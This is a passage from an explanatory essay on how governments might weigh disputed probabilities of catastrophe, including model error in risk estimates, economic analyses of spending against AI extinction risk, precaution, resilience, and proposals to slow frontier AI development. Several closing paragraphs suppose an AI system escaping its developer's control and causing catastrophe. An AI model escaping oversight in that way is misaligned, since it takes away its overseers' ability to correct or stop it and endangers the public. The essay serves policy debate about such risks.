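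A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
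- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected at most 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. A safety study for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of one such disaster below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk the study reported. The argument did contain a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Two researchers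 pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake was harmless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva would create a disastrous black hole. A number that small is almost no guide to the real risk, because the chance of a mistake is so much larger.

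Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in a report is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than stated, not lower, because when an estimate is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. They also respond to the objection that no argument is certain, so no activity could count as safe. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both would have to fail. Finally, they apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should trust the estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

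Asteroid estimates stand up well to this test because astronomers have a second argument. The chance that an asteroid of 10 kilometres or more hits this century is 1 in 150 million if astronomers have found all such asteroids and calculated their orbits correctly. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake. In that case the risk would be something like the long-run average of 1 in 1.5 million, which roughly agrees with the record of past impacts. The formula then gives a total risk of about 1 in 136 million, so allowing for a mistake raises the estimate by only about a tenth.

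The formula affects Ord's 10% estimate for AI differently, because it can lower the estimate as well as raise it. If there is a 50% chance that his reasoning is unsound, and the risk in that case is 1%, the total falls to 5.5%. If the risk in that case is 40%, the total rises to 25%. There is no evidence comparable to the record of past asteroid impacts for choosing between these figures. Model error is therefore no reason to think that 10% is too low. It mainly shows that the second term depends on judgement as much as the first does.

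### The case for comparing anyway

A government that refuses to compare the two risks still has to divide its budget between them, and the division implies a view about which is more urgent or easier to reduce. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. According to the paper, their evidence differs from the evidence about AI only in degree. That is true, but the difference matters because Ord was judging a machine that nobody had built, whereas the shuttle had already flown.

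Ord published figures because he thought it would be almost irresponsible to write a book calling risks "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. RAND's "deeply uncertain" and Anthropic's "low" could also describe very different probabilities.

A comparison can be useful even if the figures are very rough. Suppose that $100 million would halve the risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets, from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million. With Ord's estimate of 10% for AI, spending the money there would do more good by this measure if it cut the AI risk by more than one part in 200,000. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would need to cut the risk by more than one part in 7,600. With Thorstad's figure, even removing the AI risk completely would reduce existential risk by less than the asteroid programme would. So a planner who thinks one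 of the first two estimates is right doesn't need to decide which. It is harder to tell whether anyone knows how to spend $100 million on AI in a way that reduces the risk at all and does not, for instance, help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

RAND has since asked specialists something closer to this. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts to find the most promising ways to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe. Experts can compare two laws without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, though they still have to agree roughly on how it would happen.

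The calculation above counts only existential catastrophes, which are a small part of the reason to spend money on asteroid defence. Ord reports that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity's existence. These methods are meant for smaller asteroids, which are far more likely to hit and could still destroy a city or a country. A planetary defence budget is therefore easier to compare with spending on floods and earthquakes than with spending on AI risk.

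## Rules for acting on disputed probabilities

A government that cannot settle whose estimate is right still has to decide what to do. The standard rule is to compare a measure's cost with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. If the disaster has a 3% chance, the programme lowers that to 2.7% and saves $30 billion on average. If the chance is 0.38%, the average saving is only $3.8 billion, less than the programme costs. The median forecasts of extinction from AI differed by this much between AI experts and superforecasters, so the decision can easily depend on whom officials ask.

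If the programme would cut the risk by a tenth, it breaks even at a risk of 1%, so officials who accept that estimate only need to agree on whether the risk is above or below 1%. At a 3% risk, the programme would break even by cutting the risk by a thirtieth, but at 0.38% it would have to cut it by more than a quarter.

People who defend this rule value its consistency. If a government pays $10 million to save a life on the roads but refuses to pay $1 million to save one from a pandemic, it could save more people by moving some of the money. The main objection is that averages describe what happens over many repetitions, and humanity can go extinct only once. Governments make thousands of decisions about separate risks, so their gains and losses largely even out. This answers the objection for floods, and perhaps for the loss of a city, but not for extinction, because there would be no later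 decisions to offset the loss.

### What economists have calculated

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Jones (2025) uses this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He points out that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3%.

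His baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction from AI over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With his other baseline values, the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, for an extinction risk δ is roughly the solution of

e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ × (1 − s)²

If the ten-year risk is 1%, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, counting only people alive today. At a 3% risk it is about 27%, and at 0.38% about 5%. Below about 0.24%, the best amount is nothing. Spending is therefore worthwhile at both disputed estimates, unlike in the $10 billion example. But the result depends just as much on how well the spending works, for which there is even less evidence. If spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, the best amount at a 1% risk is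 also nothing.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance that AI, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic will kill at least 5 billion people in the next century. This gives an American about a 1% chance of dying that way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of the 17% comes from Ord's figure for AI. Without it, the personal risk would be about 0.45%, still several times the risk from cars. A reader who rejects every forecast about AI could therefore accept most of Shulman and Thornley's argument and spend the money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

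Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether anyone should build transformative AI at all. They find that even if it raised economic growth to 30% a year, it would be worth building only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%. Jones had earlier found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, so the acceptable risk of extinction depends partly on how much AI is expected to extend lives. If nobody can stop the development of AI, Growiec and Prettner think society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun estimates.

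*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a 2007 study by Jason Matheny, who found that halving the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact this century would be worth far more than it cost. The 2025 paper puts that chance at about 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million per century. Halving it would save an average of 4,000 of today's 8 billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, an American figure that is too high for most of the world, halving the risk is worth $40 billion.

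### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

The benefit of reducing asteroid risk is far larger if the calculation includes people who have not been born. If the population stayed at 8 billion for a million years, halving this century's risk would save about 56 million lives on average instead of 4,000. Discounting future lives reduces the larger figure. At a rate of 3% a year, one life today counts as much as 2.6 million lives in 500 years. The 2025 paper uses a rate of zero in its main calculation so that every generation counts equally. The choice of rate depends on a judgment about how to value future lives, which astronomy can't settle.

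In an expected-value calculation, large enough stakes can justify almost anything. Suppose someone claims that an experiment has a one in a trillion chance of preventing 10 million billion future lives. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, so at $10 million per life a government should pay up to $100 billion to stop the experiment. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, the limit would be $100 million, but nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

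The stakes can be as uncertain as the probability. The judge Richard Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion when he considered whether particle accelerators were worth their risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that he used $50,000 per life, a figure based on what people pay to avoid very small risks. Evidence from workers suggests about $5 million per life, which would make extinction a hundred times more costly. Posner also had to make up a figure for the yearly benefits of the research.

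The philosopher Huw Price answers in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that officials have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. That is true of most published estimates, though not of David Thorstad's 1 in 5 million. A more general reply is that at a probability of one in a trillion, a speculative benefit is as easy to invent as a speculative harm, so the forbidden experiment might just as easily have saved everyone.

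Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments leave future generations out of the calculation. They say that the argument from future people "overshoots" because it would require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. They expect policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as policies that count future generations. If voters also want to pay for refuges that would help civilisation recover, governments can fund those separately. This is probably the best answer for a democracy, although it mostly avoids the philosophical problem.

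### Precaution

Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Applying this rule requires only rough probabilities. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic shuttle failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100. The day before *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers first recommended a delay, then overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. A short delay was worthwhile whichever estimate was right.

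For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to acceptable risk, at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He does not say whether the limit would apply to each AI system, each year or each century. Regulators also could not show that a system met it, because being 95% confident that a risk is below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure. Airlines make that many flights in ten months, but companies release only a few leading AI models a year. If applied to what people may build, the limit would probably rule out advanced AI altogether. It makes more sense as a test of which warnings to take seriously, which is mostly how Price uses it. He is mainly criticizing a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday.

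The usual objection is that precautions also do harm. *Challenger* could have flown on a warmer day, but during a long delay to AI, people it would have cured might die. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because regulation would hold back extraordinary benefits. In response, the paper cites Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, whose work opponents of such regulation often use. Sunstein accepts that when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can determine its probability, "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense".

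In such cases Sunstein wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal, without first proving that the goal is worth the cost. For example, a regulator that has decided to prevent the theft of an AI model that can design viruses would pick the least expensive safeguard that works, without needing to know the probability of a pandemic. But someone still has to choose the goal, and a goal that makes sense at $10 million may not at $100 billion. Sunstein's rule is most useful when an adequate precaution is clearly affordable.

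### Policies that work at many probabilities

Another approach is to choose a policy that does reasonably well whichever estimate is right. The table compares two invented policies for reducing the risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Better defences for hospitals and power grids cost $5 billion, save $4 billion by preventing ordinary crime, and cut the risk by a twentieth. Strict limits on AI development cost $100 billion and halve the risk.

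| Chance of disaster | Net benefit of better defences | Net benefit of strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $0.9 billion | −$81 billion |
| 3% | $14 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $49 billion | $400 billion |

The defences are worth buying in every row, but they are not always better than the limits. A planner can compare the two policies by their regret, which is how far each one's result falls short of the best available at a given probability. If the risk is between 0.38% and 3%, the largest possible regret is $36 billion for the defences and about $82 billion for the limits, so the defences are the safer choice. A planner who thinks the risk could also be 10% would choose the limits, because the regret for the defences could then reach $351 billion.

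People who disagree about the probability will therefore also disagree about which range to consider. The range is usually easier to argue about, and a government can buy the defences while the argument continues.

Narayanan and Kapoor use similar reasoning in their paper *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, and they prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. The table shows that resilience is the safer choice only if a risk as high as 10% is too implausible to plan for, or if strict limits would work badly.

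### Buying information first

Officials could also pay for a study before they spend the $10 billion. Suppose they think the 3% and 0.38% estimates are equally likely to be right. The original programme gains $20 billion if the risk is 3% and loses $6.2 billion if it is 0.38%, so buying it immediately gains $6.9 billion on average. If a study could reveal which estimate was right, they would buy the programme only at 3%, and the average gain would be $10 billion. The study is worth up to $3.1 billion, even though they would have bought the programme without it. But if waiting for the study creates more than a 31% chance that the programme would come too late, they should buy it now.

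Waiting carries little risk for most newly found asteroids, because a few more observations usually rule out an impact. It becomes much riskier when an asteroid is about to fade from view and a deflection mission would take years to build.

For AI, no study can show whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate is right. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks research on AI risk could easily take decades to mature. He warns that early rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, while late ones may leave people exposed to high risks. His partial solution is for companies to make "if-then" commitments early, based on rough capability thresholds, and revise them as they learn. However, a company could revise its commitments until they mean very little. Karnofsky wants critics to focus less on rigour and more on how often companies update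 their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions.

Laws that require disclosure are another way to get information. Amodei explains that Anthropic at first supported transparency laws because legislation written too early could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Evidence from the disclosures could then help legislators write more precise rules. By June 2026 he wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. It is sensible to move from disclosure to restrictions as waiting becomes more dangerous.

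People who want to slow AI down can also appeal to the value of information. Jones cites Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas legislators can repeal a bad rule, even if they can't recover the time it wasted. So both sides can say they are only waiting for evidence, one before restricting AI and the other before allowing a release.

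### Who has to justify the number

Price concludes that the burden of proof depends on which mistake does more harm, drawing on two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price treats AI like a possible heart attack, so he thinks dismissing the danger requires an exceptionally strong case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat it more like a criminal trial, where whoever would restrict people's freedom bears the burden. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that a good explanation matters most when the costs are high and fall mainly on some groups.

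Neither medical testing nor a criminal trial is a very good comparison for regulating AI. A heart test takes up a healthy patient's afternoon, but a ban on openly released models could ruin a small company. A defendant doesn't usually endanger the jury during the trial, whereas a company can expose the public to a risk the whole time officials are collecting proof.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, proposes a more detailed test. They think a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order against releasing open models, issued to stop future bioterrorists, would do all three, whereas a law that let inspectors watch how a company trains its own models would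 do at most one. If a system escapes its developer's control, the developer is directly responsible, so the concern about burdening the wrong people mostly does not apply. Under their test, rules about training and internal use therefore need much less justification than limits on what the public may download.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts part of their argument. He writes that regulation can coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right, and that rules often backfire, so they should impose no more burden than necessary. A company likewise owes reasons to the people it exposes to a risk, and a lack of proof of danger is a weak one.

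### Resilience or a slower pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences have to work even against attackers who have one. The Knight essay recommends paying people to report software flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so they are useful whatever the probability of an AI catastrophe.

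Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting access to the best models would gain a few months at most. Governments can control enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and rivals catch up quickly. They point out that automatic tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became essential to defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the advantage during a painful period of the early internet, and that AI could bring another such period.

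The biggest practical problem with resilience is that it depends on many agencies and companies doing ordinary work well, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of this. Resilience also offers little protection against a system that its own developer cannot control, because such a system could cause extinction, which leaves no chance to recover. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI can conduct open-ended research, to get early warning of that danger. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written.

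Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow the leading companies down. He rejects the idea that AI has some fixed probability of disaster, like a roll of the dice, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five requirements he proposes for companies at or near the frontier:

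- They would assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally, as well as before they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and regulators could block unacceptable ones.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large advance, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and regulators could extend the wait.
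- Regulators could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day version of the wait, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a fairly short delay can be useful even if people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe.

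The wait may still be too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, who says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A simple calculation supports him. If a company takes six months to develop each model, adding a 14-day wait lengthens the process by about 8%, and adding a 90-day wait lengthens it by half. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so even with the 90-day wait they would improve about a third faster than they used to. The actual slowdown would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

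Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators would know when to use their powers. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will become, so official approval could make risky development look safe. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but expects Anthropic to keep lobbying against strong laws. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

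These objections matter more for loss of control than for misuse. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give people valuable time. If an AI model makes cyberattacks easier, hospitals can use an extra three months to repair their systems, so the delay helps even if a rival then releases a similar model. But if the danger is that a company cannot control its own model, three months help only if researchers can find the fault in that time and someone then has the authority to stop the company.
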